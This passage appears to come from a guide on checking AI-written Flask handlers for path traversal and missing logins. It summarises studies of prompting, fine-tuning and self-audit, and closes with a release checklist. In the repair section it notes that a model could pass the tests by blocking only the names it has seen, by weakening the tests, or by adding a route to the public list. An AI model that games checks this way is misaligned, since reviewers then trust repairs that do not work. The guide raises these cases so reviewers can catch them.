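The login test covers only the routes registered under the test's configuration. If a developer registers a debugging route only when a certain setting is on, the test misses that route when the setting is off. The test also skips routes on the public list, so it won't catch a private route listed there. An ownership test for deleting invoices doesn't check downloading them, which may use different code.

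### Giving the model something to repair

When a test fails, the reviewer can give the flaw back to a model. The request should contain the finding, the rule that the code must follow, and the failing test:

> CodeQL reports path traversal in `img()` in `app.py`. The `name` parameter comes from the visitor and reaches `send_file`. The handler must never send a file from outside `images`, whatever `name` contains. `test_img_stays_in_folder` fails for `../marker.png`. Repair the handler so that this test and `test_img_sends_image` both pass. Don't change the tests or any other route.

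The finding shows the model where to look, and the model and the reviewer can use the test to check the result. The rule matters because without it a model could pass the test by refusing any name that contains `marker`. For missing authentication, the finding can be as simple as "`POST /admin/reindex` returns 200 to a visitor who hasn't logged in", and the rule should specify which users may perform the action.

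An agent could also make a test pass by weakening it, or by adding `/admin/reindex` to the public list, so the reviewer should check changes to the tests and the list before the repair itself. Keeping one or two traversal names out of the request to the model also helps, because the model then can't pass the tests by blocking only the names it has seen.

There is some evidence that giving models specific findings helps them repair code. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which Copilot Chat received the analysers' warnings and fixed up to 55.5% of the weaknesses, so almost half remained even with the warnings. In another experiment, by Yan and colleagues, models had to find the flaws themselves, and security improved by at most 28%. The experiments differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

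### General remedies and new flaws

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also tested four remedies of their own on the five models and four languages from their baseline experiment:

- **Negative example prompting** shows the model insecure code and tells it not to write code like that.
- **Chain-of-thought prompting** normally asks a model to reason step by step. In this study, it was closer to a checklist, with items such as validating input and preventing cross-site scripting. The published example mentions neither file paths nor logins.
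- **Meta prompting** asks the model to write a prompt for secure coding, then adds that prompt to the task.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples of secure code. The researchers couldn't do this with GPT-5 because OpenAI didn't offer it.

With each remedy, the models completed every task ten more times in each language. The table shows the average reduction in the number of programs with at least one weakness.

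| Language | Negative examples | Chain of thought | Meta prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 14% | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Go | 35% | 50% | 62% | 87% |
| JavaScript | 6% increase | 24% | 30% | 51% |
| Java | 3% | 10% | 19% | 41% |

Fine-tuning did best, but the training examples were secure solutions to the same half-written programs that the researchers used for testing. The models had in effect been trained on the answers, so these results don't show how well they would write a new handler.

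Even so, some path traversal remained after fine-tuning, which reduced it by 87% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only by 62% for GPT-4.1. Negative examples worked poorly on the path traversal task in all four languages, and so did meta prompting with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, meta prompting increased the number of weaknesses in the Python version of the upload task, the task where path traversal was most common.

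Missing authentication was too rare in the original code for the study to show which remedy works against it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reported reduction is 100% with both negative examples and chain-of-thought prompting, but that is a drop from one case to zero.

The remedies also introduced new weaknesses. Averaged across the models, these appeared in about 23% of task-language combinations with chain-of-thought prompting, 20% with each of the other two prompts, and 11% with fine-tuning. Only GPT-4.1 introduced missing authentication. Other new flaws came from the security code. Several models added regular expressions (patterns for checking text) that can take extremely long to process certain inputs, which an attacker could use to tie up the server.

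Some of these new weaknesses may be due to chance, because the models wrote new programs instead of making small edits. To separate chance from the effect of the remedy, the researchers would have needed a second batch of programs written without any remedy. They also didn't run the code, so a program could count as improved even if it no longer worked.

Every check should run again after a repair, including those the code passed before. A model that fixes how an upload handler treats file names may rewrite the whole function and drop the login decorator. The traversal test would then pass, and only the login test would reveal the new flaw.

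### Asking the model to audit its own login code

In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding assistants improve when they have to audit their own work. They used Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot, the last with two Claude models. Each assistant built a small Flask application with a landing page, registration, login and a dashboard for logged-in users.

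The researchers used four prompts:

1. **Basic:** a description of the application, with a request to make it production-ready.
2. **Secure:** the same description, but asking for a "secure and clean" system.
3. **Guidelines:** the secure prompt plus a summary of the authentication guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency.
4. **Reprompting:** an instruction to compare the existing code with those guidelines, list what was complete, partly complete or missing, and then add what was missing.

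They read the code and attacked the running applications, for example by guessing passwords repeatedly and sending forged requests from another page.

The word "secure" helped only a little and not consistently. The guidelines made a clear difference, and the assistants scored highest after the audit. Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, added a timeout for inactive users only at that stage. But several protections were still missing at the end:

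| Assistant | Protection against forged requests | Security headers |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missing | Missing |
| Cursor, free version | Present | Missing |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Missing | Missing |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Present | Present |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | Present | Present |

The audit made no difference to either column. The assistants whose code had these protections at the end already included them when the guidelines were in the first prompt. The guidelines didn't mention forged requests or security headers, which may explain why the audit didn't add these protections. An audit can only compare code with the requirements it is given, so a reviewer who wants a model to check file paths should include a rule about them in the request.

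Singh and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that iterative reprompting is necessary for thorough security. Their published prompt asks for one audit and one revision, so the study doesn't show what further rounds would do. Their score also includes some questionable items. For example, it marks code down for not generating a salt explicitly, although Werkzeug's password function adds one automatically.

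For missing authentication, the study has the same limitation as the earlier experiments. Even the basic prompt said that only logged-in users could open the dashboard, so the results concern the quality of a login system and don't show whether an audit would find a route that someone forgot to protect.

More rounds can also make code worse. Andročec cites an experiment by Shukla, Joshi and Syed in which five rounds of AI-assisted refinement increased critical vulnerabilities by 37.6%. It makes sense to run the tests after each round and keep the last version that passed. If two attempts fail, a person should probably make the repair, since the fix for either flaw is often only a line or two.

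### Deciding whether to accept a handler

The order below starts with the decisions that the later checks depend on. Any result in the last column should block the release.

| Step | Check | Block the release if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide who may use each route | A route has no entry, or nobody can explain why it is public |
| 2 | Send ordinary requests | A legitimate user can't complete the task |
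| 3 | Send every protected request without a login | The application doesn't refuse one of them |
| 4 | Repeat the requests as a second user and in each role | Someone can read or change a record they shouldn't |
| 5 | Run the traversal tests on every handler that takes any part of a path from a visitor | The marker's text appears in a response, or a file outside the folder changes |
| 6 | Scan the code with rules that cover Flask | A path traversal or access finding has no fix and no written reason for dismissing it |
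| 7 | Read each path check and guard, and any changes to the tests or the public list | The code uses a different path from the one it checked, or a change weakens a test |

After any repair, the checks start again from step 2, or from step 1 if the repair added a route. Steps 2 to 6 can run automatically on every proposed change, so repeating them takes little effort. The first and last steps need a person who knows what the application is for.

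A handler that returns an error instead of cleanly refusing a request needn't block a release if the tester has confirmed that it exposed and changed nothing. A missing security header on a page without sensitive data needn't block one either. An administration route that requires no login should block the release, even if no page links to it and the team plans to add the login next week. If the team can't protect the route yet, it can remove the route from the release.
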